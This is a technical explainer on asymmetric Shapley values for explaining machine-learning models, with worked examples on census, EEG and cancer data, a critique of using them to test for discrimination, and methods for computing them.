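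Positivity is a reasonable requirement for an explanation. Negative attributions are normal when a fact lowers the prediction. But learning the applicant's income never lowers her expected score, whether or not one knows her schooling, so an attribution of −1 for income would be absurd. Frye and colleagues' definition already excludes such results, and adding positivity to their axioms would repair the claim.

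The repaired theorem still doesn't determine the weights. For this applicant, schooling can receive any number of points from 0 to 8, with the rest going to income. Without symmetry, an analyst can't use the axioms to justify choosing the distal order over the proximate one, or over any mixture of the two.

### What the reviewers questioned

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted Frye and colleagues' paper in 2020 and published the reviews. The five reviewers mostly liked the idea, and one praised it as simple but powerful. Another pointed out that ASVs were quasi-values under a new name and asked for a proof or citation to support the uniqueness claim. The published paper cites theorems by Weber and by Monderer and Samet.

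The more serious doubts were about causality. One reviewer found the argument against symmetry "a bit circular". It does start from a wish to credit the cause and end by dropping the axiom that prevents this. The same reviewer thought the connection between ASVs and causality rested on intuition, and complained that the authors had replied only that three of the four axioms still hold. After reading the reply, two other reviewers also wrote that it wasn't clear to them how the method incorporates causal knowledge.

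This criticism is largely right. The causal graph affects only the choice of orders, and every coalition value still describes what one fact predicts. Schooling's 8 points are the average score of people with her schooling minus the average score of everyone. This difference equals the effect of giving people more schooling only under further assumptions, for instance that parental wealth doesn't raise both schooling and income.

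Another reviewer asked about a case where one feature causes another but the model treats the two alike. ASVs would still give the cause a higher score, and the reviewer wondered whether that explanation would be wrong. The reply satisfied this reviewer about what ASVs explain, but not about why they explain it better than methods that ignore causes. The higher score would mislead a developer who wants to know how the model uses its inputs. It makes more sense for someone asking how an applicant's background came to be reflected in her score.

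The reviewers also objected to the switch between distal and proximate orders. Frye and colleagues let causes enter first when they explain income predictions, but they reverse the order when they test a model for discrimination. In the published paper, they announce the switch in advance. One reviewer thought this helped but wasn't enough, because readers still wouldn't know when or why to use either order.

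The definitions suggest that the distal order suits someone who wants to know how much a root cause predicts about the output, including what it predicts through its effects. The proximate order suits someone who wants to know what the cause adds once those effects are known. For example, a university checking its admissions model may accept that men and women apply to different departments, and ask whether gender still changes the prediction after accounting for department. To answer that question, department has to enter before gender.

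## Asymmetric values applied to income, brain-signal and cancer data

Frye and colleagues tried the distal order on census records and on recordings of brain activity. More recently, *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) used the same order to measure how much gene data contribute to a cancer prognosis. These studies mostly explain how well a model performs across a whole data set, whereas the schooling example explained one applicant's score.

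### Dividing up a model's accuracy

For a classifier, let A(S) be the average probability, over all cases, that the model gives to the correct class when it has only the features in S. A feature's global ASV is the average of its local ASVs, and the global ASVs of all the features add up to A(all) − A(none).

A(S) is again the accuracy of answers drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities. It can differ widely from ordinary accuracy, which counts how often the most probable answer is right. For example, if there are two possible answers and a model always gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, its ordinary accuracy is 100% but A(all) is 60%.

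Suppose that every feature in a set U enters before every feature outside it. Each order then passes through U on its way from no features to all of them, so the global ASVs of the features in U sum to

A(U) − A(none)

and those of the remaining features sum to A(all) − A(U). The first sum is the accuracy the model gains from U alone, and the second is what the other features add to it.

### Sex and income in the census data

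The census task is again to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units on three-quarters of the data. On the remaining quarter, the network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 76% for always guessing the more common class.

They then computed three sets of global values. The marginal values showed that the network relied more on marital status than on the relationship field. The conditional values gave these two features equal credit because they are closely correlated. For the ASVs, age, sex, native country and race had to enter before the other eight features, among them education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value, but its ASV was the largest, at about 3% of the accuracy.

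The three per cent attributed to sex is large relative to the total shared by the features. If the network's average prediction matches the class balance, A(none) is about 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.64. A(all) should be somewhat below 0.847, since drawing answers at random is less accurate than choosing the most probable one. The twelve features therefore share at most 0.21, and sex's 0.03 is at least a seventh of the total.

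The conditional values and the ASVs differ only in how they weight the feature orders, so the rise must come from the imposed order. Sex helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and the network uses these to predict income. When sex enters first, it gets credit for all the information about income that it shares with these features.

The large ASV therefore shows that a person's sex is a good guide to the network's prediction. Like any conditional value, it doesn't show that the network uses the sex field. It also doesn't measure the causal effect of sex. The four features came first because the other eight can't influence them, but survey sampling could still create part of the association between sex and marital status.

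Frye and colleagues write that putting the four features first makes their values at least as large as before. This was true in the census data but isn't true in general, as the example of the applicant with a degree and a job showed.

The error bars cover only the chance variation from estimating each value with a million random samples. They exclude any errors from the second neural network, which filled in the missing features and was not tuned by Frye and colleagues. An analyst could partly check the result for sex without that network by averaging the model's predictions separately for men and women.

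### One second of brain activity

The second data set contains electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Each recording lasts one second and consists of 178 measurements. Most seizures last between 30 and 120 seconds, so each recording falls either entirely within a seizure or entirely outside one. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes the measurements one after another, to tell seizure recordings from the others. It was 98.3% accurate on data in which the larger class makes up 80%.

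Requiring earlier measurements to enter before later ones leaves a single order. The global ASV of time step t is then the accuracy gained by adding that step to all the previous ones:

Φ(t) = A(steps 1 to t) − A(steps 1 to t − 1)

Adding these values up makes the intermediate terms cancel. The ASVs of the first three steps, for instance, sum to

[A(1) − A(none)] + [A(1, 2) − A(1)] + [A(1, 2, 3) − A(1, 2)] = A(1, 2, 3) − A(none)

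This is a telescoping sum, so the running total at any step is the accuracy the network gains from the signal up to that point.

After 25 steps, or about 0.14 seconds, the ASVs had fallen by a factor of about 100. The symmetric values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole second. This comparison isolates the effect of asymmetry less well than the one in the census data, because the symmetric values used the marginal rule and the ASVs the conditional rule. Symmetric conditional values would probably also be spread over the whole recording, since no part of it is special, but Frye and colleagues don't report them.

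They checked the running totals of the ASVs by training new networks for each time step on only the signal up to that step, repeating the training five times. The accuracies of these networks closely followed the running totals.

The drug survey showed the same agreement between conditional values and retrained models. If the network is accurate, this agreement should hold for any feature order. With time reversed, for example, the running totals should match the accuracy of networks trained on the end of the signal. The check therefore supports reading global ASVs as gains in accuracy, but not the choice of time order.

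One NeurIPS reviewer objected that evidence of a seizure could appear anywhere in the recording. Another understood why the method moved credit to the early steps, but not why this made the explanation better. Frye and colleagues describe each recording as an arbitrary snapshot in which no region is systematically more predictive than another. If every recording had started 50 steps later, the method would have given the credit to the first 25 or so steps after the new start. Steps therefore get large values because they come early in the file, regardless of what the brain was doing at the time.

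A seizure already under way affects all 178 measurements, so the first ones are not the root cause of the rest. Time order guarantees only that later measurements didn't cause earlier ones.

The objection doesn't affect the finding that the signal is redundant. The network can learn nearly everything it needs from 0.14 seconds of signal, and other stretches of the same length should work about as well because the starting point is arbitrary. This would be useful to someone designing a fast seizure alarm. A doctor who wants to know which spike made the network report a seizure would need values for that patient's recording, and even those, if computed in time order, would favour the first of several similar spikes.

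### Choosing features without retraining

Frye and colleagues suggest using global ASVs to decide which features to drop from a model. If the ASVs of the features outside the retained set U sum to 0.01, removing those features should lower accuracy by about 0.01. The analyst can estimate this without training a smaller model.

The NeurIPS reviewer who raised the first objection also doubted that this saves any work. To test one set U, training one model on U may take less work than computing ASVs for every case in the data. The analyst doesn't need the ASVs for this purpose, because A(all) − A(U) gives the same answer without averaging over orders. The reviewer also saw no reason to drop the end of an EEG and would have preferred a test on data where feature selection makes sense.

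The method is more attractive when there are many sets to compare. Retraining five networks at each of 178 steps means training 890 networks, whereas one model of the missing features can cover every set. That model still has to be reliable. The results also refer to A(S), so they don't directly predict changes in ordinary accuracy.

Retraining a model without a feature can also give a different answer from hiding that feature in the full model. Van de Wiel and colleagues simulated an outcome that depends on the square of a disease measure, which in turn depends on a gene. When they hid the disease measure from the full model, the gene's Shapley values showed the curved effect it has on the outcome through the disease measure. When they retrained without the disease measure, the curve disappeared, because their smaller model allowed the gene only a straight-line effect. An analyst who used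 such a restricted model would get less accuracy than the ASVs suggest.

### Genes and tumour stage

Van de Wiel and colleagues started from the observation that adding gene data to a model that already has clinical information often improves its predictions only slightly. The reason may be that tumour stage already contains much of the information in the gene data, but researchers may conclude that the genes are irrelevant to the disease.

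Their data describe 845 people with colorectal cancer. The outcome is how long each survived without a relapse, and 253 reached that end point during the study. The researchers trained the models on 676 patients and tested them on the other 169. Their main model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with separate settings for the gene expression data and the other variables.

They measured performance with the C-index, the proportion of pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the one who relapsed first. A pair counts only if the data show who that was. For example, if one patient left the study after two years without a relapse and another relapsed after three, the pair is excluded because the first patient might have relapsed before or after the second. Random guessing gives a C-index of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

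The full model reached 0.754. A model trained without the gene data reached 0.731, only 0.023 lower. Van de Wiel and colleagues then divided the full model's C-index among the features using the conditional rule, first with all orders and then only with those in which the genes enter before tumour stage:

| | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level (guessing) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
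| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.754 | 0.754 |

The genes account for about half of the improvement over guessing in the symmetric column and about two-thirds in the asymmetric one. Two other models showed the same shift. In a ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients, the value for the genes rose from 0.075 to 0.143 and the value for stage fell from 0.118 to 0.058, which put the genes ahead of stage.

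Van de Wiel and colleagues call the modest importance suggested by the drop of 0.023 misleading, but whether it is depends on the question. Removing the genes is roughly the same as letting them enter last, so 0.023 is what they add for a doctor who already knows the patient's stage, age, gender and tumour site. A hospital deciding whether to pay for gene tests on such patients should look at this number. The 0.173 also includes information that the genes share with stage, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how well the genes can predict the course of the disease.

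The size of the shift also depends on details of the analysis. The gene data entered as three features, which were the activity of 500 genes, an established molecular subtype, and the tumour stage that another random forest predicted from gene activity. The 500 genes rose only from 0.076 to 0.082, while the subtype rose from 0.028 to 0.043 and the predicted stage from 0.025 to 0.048. Van de Wiel and colleagues explain that the forest restrains these two summaries less than the 500 genes. But they also built the predicted stage to resemble the real one, and a feature gains most from entering before one it resembles. The gene data might have gained less without the predicted stage.

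About a third of the genes' gain came from age, gender and tumour site, although the imposed order doesn't constrain them. Their positions changed as a side effect, as postcode's did in the earlier example. Each gene feature now enters before age in 60% of the orders instead of 50%.

In a simple case, the asymmetric value has a causal meaning. Van de Wiel and colleagues show that if one gene influences stage, the two have no common causes, and the model is linear, then the gene's value is its direct effect on the prediction plus its effect through stage. Schooling's 8 points are an example, because its direct effect is 0 and its effect through income is 10 × 0.8 = 8.

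The cancer data are more complicated because the researchers don't know which way the influences run between the genes and features such as age or tumour site, or whether hidden causes affect both. They therefore warn readers not to interpret the Shapley values causally without further assumptions. Even placing genes before stage is questionable. This order assumes that genomic changes lie close to the root of the disease, but the data measure gene activity, which a tumour's progress can also alter.

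### When the later feature gets more

In the census, seizure and cancer data, the features that entered first gained credit. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that features entering first can also lose credit with real data. They measured how much of the variation in an outcome a set of features accounts for, and divided that amount among the features in the same way.

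One data set covers violent crime in 2,215 American communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 accounts for 7.6% of the variation by itself, and the share of men who have never married accounts for 9.2%. Together they account for 22.7%, more than the sum of 16.8%, although one would expect less than the sum because the two are strongly correlated. If an analyst treats age as the root cause and enters it first, age gets 7.6% and marital status gets the other 15.1%, so the assumed root cause receives the smaller share.

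Kelen and colleagues recommend using ASVs with additive models, which can't use most combined effects because each feature has its own separate term. In the crime data, the two features then account for 10.8% together, and whichever enters second gets much less than it would alone. Additive models are less accurate, but the size of the loss varies a great deal between datasets. With all 124 features, the additive model leaves 41% of the variation in crime unexplained, compared with 38% for an unrestricted model. For air pollution in five Chinese cities, the figures are 83% and 63%.

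Kelen and colleagues also tried ASVs on 19.3 million rows of data from a mobile phone network, to trace the causes of slow downloads. Experts sorted the 78 features into ten groups and drew a causal graph of them. The additive model left 47% of the variation unexplained and the unrestricted one 44%, and the two models gave most groups similar shares. Kelen and colleagues take these modest differences as a sign that the causal order is correct and that there are no confounders. The gap in accuracy can't show this, because reversing every arrow in the graph would leave both models' predictions unchanged. It does suggest that the groups act mostly separately, so combined effects like the one in the crime data probably had little influence on the shares.

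## Testing a model for unfair discrimination

The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for department choice, researchers found that women's acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to define discrimination by the path by which gender affects a decision. Frye and colleagues use ASVs to test for this kind of discrimination.

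The definition requires a causal graph that includes the decision and a sensitive attribute, such as gender. Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable resolving if people accept the attribute's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a path of arrows runs from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, the definition allows a university to admit fewer women because more of them apply to competitive departments, but not to mark women down within a department or favour applicants with referrals that mostly men receive.

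### Why department enters before gender

Frye and colleagues use a variant of the proximate order that requires every resolving variable to enter before every sensitive attribute. Gender then gets no credit for its influence through department, an influence the definition permits.

With only these two features, the global ASV of gender is

A(department, gender) − A(department)

where A is again the average probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Any other features can enter at any point, and the ASV averages over their positions.

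### The admissions experiment

Frye and colleagues tried this on two simulated data sets that record each applicant's gender, department, test score and admission result. Half of the applicants are men, and test scores have the same distribution for both genders. In the "fair" data, admission depends only on test score and department. The university admits 62% of men and 38% of women, and the whole gap arises because women mostly apply to the more competitive department. In the "unfair" data, a referral also improves an applicant's chances. Two-thirds of men and one-third of women have a referral, but the data don't record this. The university now admits 64% of men and 36% of women, so it is hard to tell the two data sets apart by their overall admission rates.

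The researchers trained a small neural network on each data set and computed global ASVs with department ordered before gender. The value for gender was zero in the fair data and positive in the unfair data. Symmetric values were generally non-zero for all three features in both data sets, so they couldn't be used to tell the two cases apart.

The equations in the paper's appendix don't match this description. In both the preprint and the published version, 80% of women and 20% of men apply to department 1, supposedly the more competitive one. The chance of admission in the fair data is

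sigmoid(test score + 2 × department − 1)

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. This makes department 1 the easier one. It admits about 70% of its applicants, while department 0 admits about 30%. Taken literally, the equations give women the 62% and men the 38%. Swapping the department labels in the admission formulas restores the reported rates for the fair data. It gives about 66% and 34% for the unfair data, close to the reported 64% and 36%, whereas the printed equations give men 45% and women 55%. The mistake is therefore probably in the write-up. It doesn't affect the main result for the fair data, where gender adds nothing once department is known under either labelling.

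Under the corrected equations, the university admits about 73% of men and 61% of women to the easier department, and 39% and 27% to the harder one. Yet for a perfect model the global ASV of gender would be only about 0.0045, or less than half a percentage point of accuracy. It is so small because the gain in accuracy depends on the square of the gap between men and women. If department and gender were the only features, the gain would be 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.115², or about 0.004, where 0.8 and 0.2 are the shares of the two genders in each department. An auditor who reads the ASV as the size of the gap would badly underestimate the unfairness.

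### Where the other features enter

A NeurIPS reviewer of Frye and colleagues' paper asked whether existing methods could also tell the two models apart. They probably could, because a perfect model of the fair data would ignore gender, so its marginal value for gender would be zero too. The model of the unfair data uses gender as a stand-in for referrals, so its marginal value for gender would not be zero.

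ASVs have an advantage when the model uses some other consequence of gender. Suppose the university did record referrals, and the model used them and ignored gender. The marginal value of gender would be zero, but the ASV would be positive. It would still show only part of the effect, because gender adds information only if it enters before referrals, which happens in a third of the orders that place department before gender. To measure the whole effect, the auditor must also require referrals to enter after gender.

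The same requirement matters when a model uses gender to correct an unfair input. Suppose a test understates women's ability by 5 points and the model adds them back. Kilbertus and colleagues derive such corrections for linear models, and show that a model without access to gender would generally have to drop the test. If department enters first, then gender, then the test, gender gets no credit, provided men and women in each department are equally able. If the test enters before gender, a woman's gender gets credit for the correction, and the auditor may mistake the correction for favouritism.

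### A biased model that passes the test

Frye and colleagues' test can fail in two ways that they don't discuss. The examples below are derived from their definitions and don't come from the published papers.

Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply to a department, and it admits 70% of each. A model gives every man a 0.8 chance of admission and every woman 0.6. For men, the average probability that it gives to the correct answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The other figures follow in the same way:

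| | Men | Women | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's chance of admission | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability given to the correct answer | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| The same, with gender hidden | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Local ASV of gender for admission | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The global ASV of gender is 0.58 − 0.58 = 0, although the model takes 0.2 off every woman's chance of admission compared with a man's. The numbers don't need to be special. If a department admits a share q of both genders, the model's average accuracy there is

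q × (average chance of admission) + (1 − q) × (average chance of rejection)

This depends only on averages over all applicants, which hiding gender doesn't change.

The same holds for Frye and colleagues' fair data, because gender doesn't help predict admission once department is known, with or without the test score. Any model would get a global ASV of zero for gender on this data, however badly it treated women. The zero in the experiment is therefore evidence about the data, not the network. Frye and colleagues themselves write that it verifies the fairness of the data, but in their abstract they promise a test for discrimination "in model predictions".

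To detect the shift, an auditor should explain the chance of admission, rather than the chance of the correct answer, and average the local ASVs separately for men and women. Averaging them over everyone would again give zero.

### A fair process that fails the test

Suppose half of the men and half of the women studied advanced mathematics at school, but the university doesn't record this. All men apply to engineering. Women apply to engineering if they studied advanced mathematics and to history if they didn't. Both departments admit 80% of applicants with advanced mathematics and 40% of those without, whatever their gender.

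The university admits 60% of men and 60% of women. Gender influences only the choice of department, which counts as legitimate, so there is no unfair path from gender to admission. But within engineering, the university admits 80% of women and 60% of men, because every woman there studied advanced mathematics and only half of the men did. Department is a collider because gender and mathematics both influence it, so among people in the same department, gender helps predict who studied advanced mathematics.

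A perfect model that receives department and gender uses both. Two-thirds of the engineering applicants are men, so the average chance of admission there is 0.67. Learning an applicant's gender lowers that chance by 0.07 for a man and raises it by 0.13 for a woman. The global ASV of gender is about 0.013, roughly three times its value for a perfect model on Frye and colleagues' unfair data.

This alarm is false for the university but correct for the model. In Kilbertus and colleagues' graphs, an arrow runs from each of a model's inputs to its output. The model gives men and women in engineering different scores, and a man with advanced mathematics could reasonably object to his score.

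If the university did record mathematics and the model used only that, there would be no path from gender to the model's output either. Gender would still get a value of about 0.004, because in a third of the permitted orders it enters after department but before mathematics. An auditor who knows that mathematics influences the choice of department can prevent this by placing mathematics before gender, but this isn't possible when the common cause is hidden.

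### What the data can't settle

Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether even an optimal predictor shows unresolved discrimination. A criterion is observational if it depends only on how the attribute, the features, the true outcome and the prediction vary together. Knowing which variables are resolving doesn't help. The theorem covers ASVs because the conditional rule depends only on how these variables vary together, and the order in which features enter adds only the labels "resolving" and "sensitive".

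The proof uses two causal graphs that produce identical data. In the first, a person's group influences an accepted feature, which in turn influences the outcome. In the second, the group influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences another feature, and the accepted feature is the sum of that other feature and a number for the group. The optimal score equals the accepted feature in both graphs, but only the second graph contains an unresolved path.

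In both graphs, if the accepted feature enters first, it determines the score completely and the group adds nothing. All ASVs of the group are therefore zero, so local values don't help here. The example relies on an exact numerical relation among the features. Under certain conditions that rule out such relations, data can reveal unresolved discrimination. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that these relations arise naturally when people design predictors.

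For this reason, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) treats a valid causal graph as a requirement for testing unresolved discrimination. Frye and colleagues recommend ASVs partly because other causal measures of fairness often need a full causal model, while the ASV test needs only a list of resolving variables. The test can still be a useful screen, but an auditor needs more of the graph to interpret a zero or a positive value.

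### Who decides which variables are legitimate

Changing the list of resolving variables can reverse the result, even with the same model and data. In the fair admissions data, gender gets zero for a perfect model when department enters before it. If the auditor doesn't accept department choice as legitimate and lets gender enter first, gender gets about 0.028, or nearly 3 percentage points of accuracy.

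In the first version of their paper, Frye and colleagues wrote that the decision about which variables to accept depends on context, and might be a matter of legal compliance, company policy or a team's moral compass. These standards can conflict. A company that wants to pass the test also has a reason to accept as many variables as it can. If the university recorded referrals and declared them legitimate, its unfair data would pass. The people whose model is under review should therefore not choose the list alone, and those who choose it should publish their reasons along with the scores.

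Even treating department choice as legitimate is debatable. Some women may choose a competitive department because they prefer the subject, others because a teacher steered them away from the alternatives. A university may also make a department competitive by giving it too few places. Labelling the whole variable "legitimate" accepts all of these influences. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that judging each path separately would be more thorough, but they consider it tedious in practice.

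Accepting no resolving variables forbids every path from the attribute to the decision. Kilbertus and colleagues call this a causal counterpart of demographic parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of the attribute. Accepting only the true outcome as a resolving variable gives a counterpart of equalized odds, which requires decisions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same outcome. Choosing resolving variables therefore means choosing between rival ideas of fairness. One of Frye and colleagues' reviewers complained that their example contained a "hidden" definition of fairness, namely that no link between the attribute and the outcome may remain once other observed variables are taken into account.

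Unresolved discrimination takes a sceptical view, in which every path from the attribute is suspect unless someone has accepted a variable on it. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer the opposite, benevolent view, which allows every path unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name, that someone has marked as unacceptable. A model shows no proxy discrimination if intervening to change the proxy would leave the distribution of its predictions unchanged. This still requires judgement because, as *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out, a proxy is also just a consequence of the attribute that people choose to label as one. The two views differ on variables that nobody has considered, so an unexamined referral system would count as discrimination under the sceptical view but not under the benevolent one.

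## Computing asymmetric values

To compute the values, an auditor who has decided which features enter first has to cover the allowed orders, whose number grows very quickly with the number of features. She also has to estimate v(S), the model's expected output, for each coalition S that those orders pass through.

### Merging orders that give the same contribution

As in the symmetric formula, orders that put the same features before a given feature can share one calculation. In Frye and colleagues' census experiment, four background features enter before the other eight, which allows 4! × 8! = 967,680 orders but only 271 different coalitions.

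To merge the orders, one has to count how many share each coalition. Write #A for the number of allowed orders of the features in a set A. Van de Wiel and colleagues show that in the value of feature i, coalition S has the weight

wᵢ(S) = #S × #(N without S and i) / #N

This is the ordinary Shapley weight, except that it counts only allowed orders.

Their example has three features: gene data G, disease stage D and a confounder C, such as age. The only known relation is that G influences D, so the allowed orders are GDC, GCD and CGD. Stage follows the genes alone in one order, and both the genes and age in the other two. Its value is therefore

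φ(D) = ⅓ [v(G, D) − v(G)] + ⅔ [v(G, C, D) − v(G, C)]

An analyst never needs v(D) or v(C, D), because no allowed order passes through them.

### Why KernelSHAP's sampling doesn't carry over

Merging isn't enough when there are many features and few known relations. With 20 features and one known relation, 786,432 coalitions remain. For ordinary Shapley values, the usual remedy is Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions with probabilities that depend only on their size, then obtains all the values by fitting a single weighted linear model. This works because a coalition of a given size has the same weight for every feature outside it. It doesn't work under a causal order, because the weight can then differ between features. In the gene example, the empty coalition has weight ⅔ for the genes, ⅓ for age and 0 for stage.

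Restricting KernelSHAP to the allowed coalitions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose v is 1 when all three features are known and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature enters last gets the full value of 1, so the asymmetric values are 0 for the genes, ⅔ for stage and ⅓ for age. The restricted fit gives −0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 instead. These also add up to 1, but the value for the genes is negative even though knowing them never lowers v.

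Van de Wiel and colleagues instead sample coalitions by drawing a random allowed order, cutting it at a random point, and taking the features before the cut. They then correct for some coalitions coming up more often than their weights warrant. The correction has to divide each weight by the probability of drawing the coalition. Their printed formula multiplies by it, which must be a slip, because the weights would then not sum to 1.

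To test the sampler, they set v to 1 for every coalition, so each feature's weights should sum to exactly 1. With 14 features and 10,000 draws, the sums for the coalitions without the feature were between 0.97 and 1.02. This tests only the weights. A Shapley value is the difference between two weighted averages of v, so a 2% error in each average can be large compared with a small value.

### A case where the causal order makes a hard problem easier

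Leaving out coalitions can have benefits besides saving time. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) studies features that follow a Naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature, the root, influences all the others, and the others are independent of one another once the root is known. For example, schooling would be the root if it influenced income, postcode and diet, and those three were not otherwise linked.

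Computing ordinary conditional Shapley values for such features is #P-hard, even for some models that read only one feature, so an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of features would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Companeetz and colleagues prove that asymmetric values are easier to compute when the same graph gives the causal order. For any family of models, computing them in polynomial time is possible exactly when it is possible to compute ordinary Shapley values for independent features in polynomial time. This is possible for decision trees but remains intractable for neural networks.

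The proof uses the fact that schooling enters first in every allowed order. Schooling's asymmetric value is therefore v(schooling) − v(none), and any algorithm that computes Shapley values for independent features can also compute these two averages. Income, postcode and diet then enter in any order. They are independent of one another once schooling is known, so their asymmetric values are ordinary Shapley values in a population where everyone has the applicant's schooling.

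Conversely, features that really are independent are a special case of Naive Bayes in which the root has no influence, so any of them can serve as the root. Averaging the asymmetric values over every choice of root gives each order equal weight and so produces the ordinary Shapley value.

Ordinary Shapley values are hard to compute because some coalitions leave out schooling. In those coalitions, a person's income and postcode are clues to her schooling, and through it to every other missing feature. However, the theorem covers only graphs in which the features share one common cause and have no other links, and real features seldom fit that pattern.

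### Trees, and sampling for larger graphs

Companeetz and colleagues merge orders much as van de Wiel and colleagues do, but for a wider range of graphs. They group orders in which the same features come before the one being scored, and call each group an equivalence class. Their algorithm for listing the classes requires a rooted tree, in which every feature except the root has exactly one direct cause. A feature's ancestors always enter before it and its descendants always enter after it, so the classes differ only in which of the remaining features have already entered.

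One can count the possibilities from the bottom of the tree up. An unrelated feature with no effects has 2 possibilities, since it is either in or out. An unrelated feature with effects is either out, along with everything below it, or in, in which case the branches below it can vary independently. Its count is therefore 1 plus the product of the counts for its direct effects.

Suppose the root has ten effects with no further links. There are 3,628,800 allowed orders, and each effect has 2⁹ = 512 classes. If the ten features instead form two chains of five below the root, there are 252 orders, and the last feature in each chain has 6 classes. Companeetz and colleagues prove that a tree with l end points and depth h has at most hˡ + 1 classes per feature. Branching matters more than depth because the number of end points is the exponent. Their conclusion that shallow trees have few classes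 does not hold for the tree with ten effects, which is as shallow as possible but has far more classes than the two chains.

Working with classes instead of individual orders can greatly reduce the computation. Their test network, Child, has 7.41 × 10¹¹ allowed orders but only about 2,003 classes per feature on average. Their program found all of these classes in less than a second on an ordinary desktop computer. The classes don't depend on the model, so an analyst can reuse them after retraining it.

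When there are too many classes, one can sample orders instead, but each allowed order must be equally likely to be drawn. In the gene example, two of the three allowed orders begin with the genes. A program that picked genes or age first with equal probability would draw the order beginning with age half of the time instead of a third. Companeetz and colleagues therefore choose each next feature with a probability proportional to the number of allowed orders that remain after choosing it.

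On the Child network, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors where the true values were very small. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error to 4% should take about 4,000 orders. Drawing the orders is fast, taking 1.1 seconds for 1,000 and 10.8 seconds for 30,000.

This sampler needs an exact count of orders, which Companeetz and colleagues can obtain quickly only for polytrees whose features have few direct links. A polytree is a directed graph that has no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Many ordinary causal graphs are not polytrees. For example, if parental wealth influences both schooling and income, and schooling influences income, the three arrows form a loop. For such graphs, Companeetz and colleagues use an older random-walk method that draws orders almost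 uniformly, but its running time grows much faster with the number of features.

The 8% also excludes the other main source of error, which is estimating v(S). The researchers could calculate v(S) exactly because they generated their data from a known network and explained decision trees. With real data, an analyst has to estimate it.

### Estimating the value of a coalition

To estimate v(schooling), one needs the incomes of people with the applicant's schooling. A common approach is to learn a model of how the features vary together, draw many plausible values for the missing ones, run the predictive model on each, and average the outputs. The shapr package, which Jullum and colleagues develop, offers several ways of doing this, and also a way of avoiding it:

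| Method | How it estimates v(S) | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal distribution | Assumes that all features are jointly normal | Fits skewed or categorical data badly |
| Gaussian copula | Converts each feature to a normal scale first | Still assumes a normal form of dependence |
| Empirical | Reuses people from the data, weighted by their similarity on the known features | Needs enough similar people |
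| Conditional inference trees | Groups people by the known features and draws from the applicant's group | Needs a new tree for every coalition |
| Masked autoencoder | Trains one neural network to fill in any set of hidden features | Takes long to train |
| Regression | Predicts the model's output directly from the known features | Depends on how well the regression fits |

The normal distribution would work well in the schooling example because it estimates income as the average income plus a slope times the difference from average schooling, which is the relationship that produced the data.

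Some features are too large for any of these methods. Van de Wiel and colleagues had 500 genes, so they summarised them in ten components that captured about half of the variation. When the genes were missing, they drew values for the ten components and used the gene profile of the patient closest to those values, so the prediction model always received a real patient's profile. Using 20 components made no qualitative difference.

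### Measuring the error

Nobody knows the true v(S) for real data, so shapr compares the estimated v(S) with the model's actual output for each person, squares the difference, and averages over people and coalitions. Jullum and colleagues call this score MSEᵥ. It equals the squared error in v(S) plus an amount that no estimate can remove, because the known features don't fully determine the output.

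Suppose schooling and income both have a variance of 1. If an analyst estimates v(schooling) perfectly, the score for that coalition is 36, because people with the same schooling still have different incomes. If she wrongly uses 0 for everyone, the score is 100. The difference, 64, is the true squared error of using 0. With real data she sees only the scores, so she can tell which method is better but not how far its estimates are from the true values.

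Olsen, in *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, gives these scores for a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals from seven features. The date enters first, then two features for the season, then four for the weather. This reduces the number of coalitions from 128 to 20:

| | Score, symmetric | Score, asymmetric | Seconds, symmetric | Seconds, asymmetric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
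| Normal distribution | 1,123,200 | 306,458 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| Conditional inference trees | 1,087,698 | 260,332 | 33.8 | 8.8 |
| Regression with boosted trees | 1,150,805 | 307,562 | 7.4 | 1.8 |

The asymmetric scores are much lower because most of the 20 allowed coalitions include the date and the season, which leaves less of the prediction to guess. The lower scores don't mean that the estimates of v(S) are better, so scores are comparable only within a column. In the asymmetric column, conditional inference trees score at least 46,000 lower than the other two methods, which is somewhat more than the uncertainty of each score (roughly 30,000 to 40,000). The comparison is slightly uneven because the asymmetric run with the normal distribution used all 20 coalitions, while the other two asymmetric runs stopped after 13.

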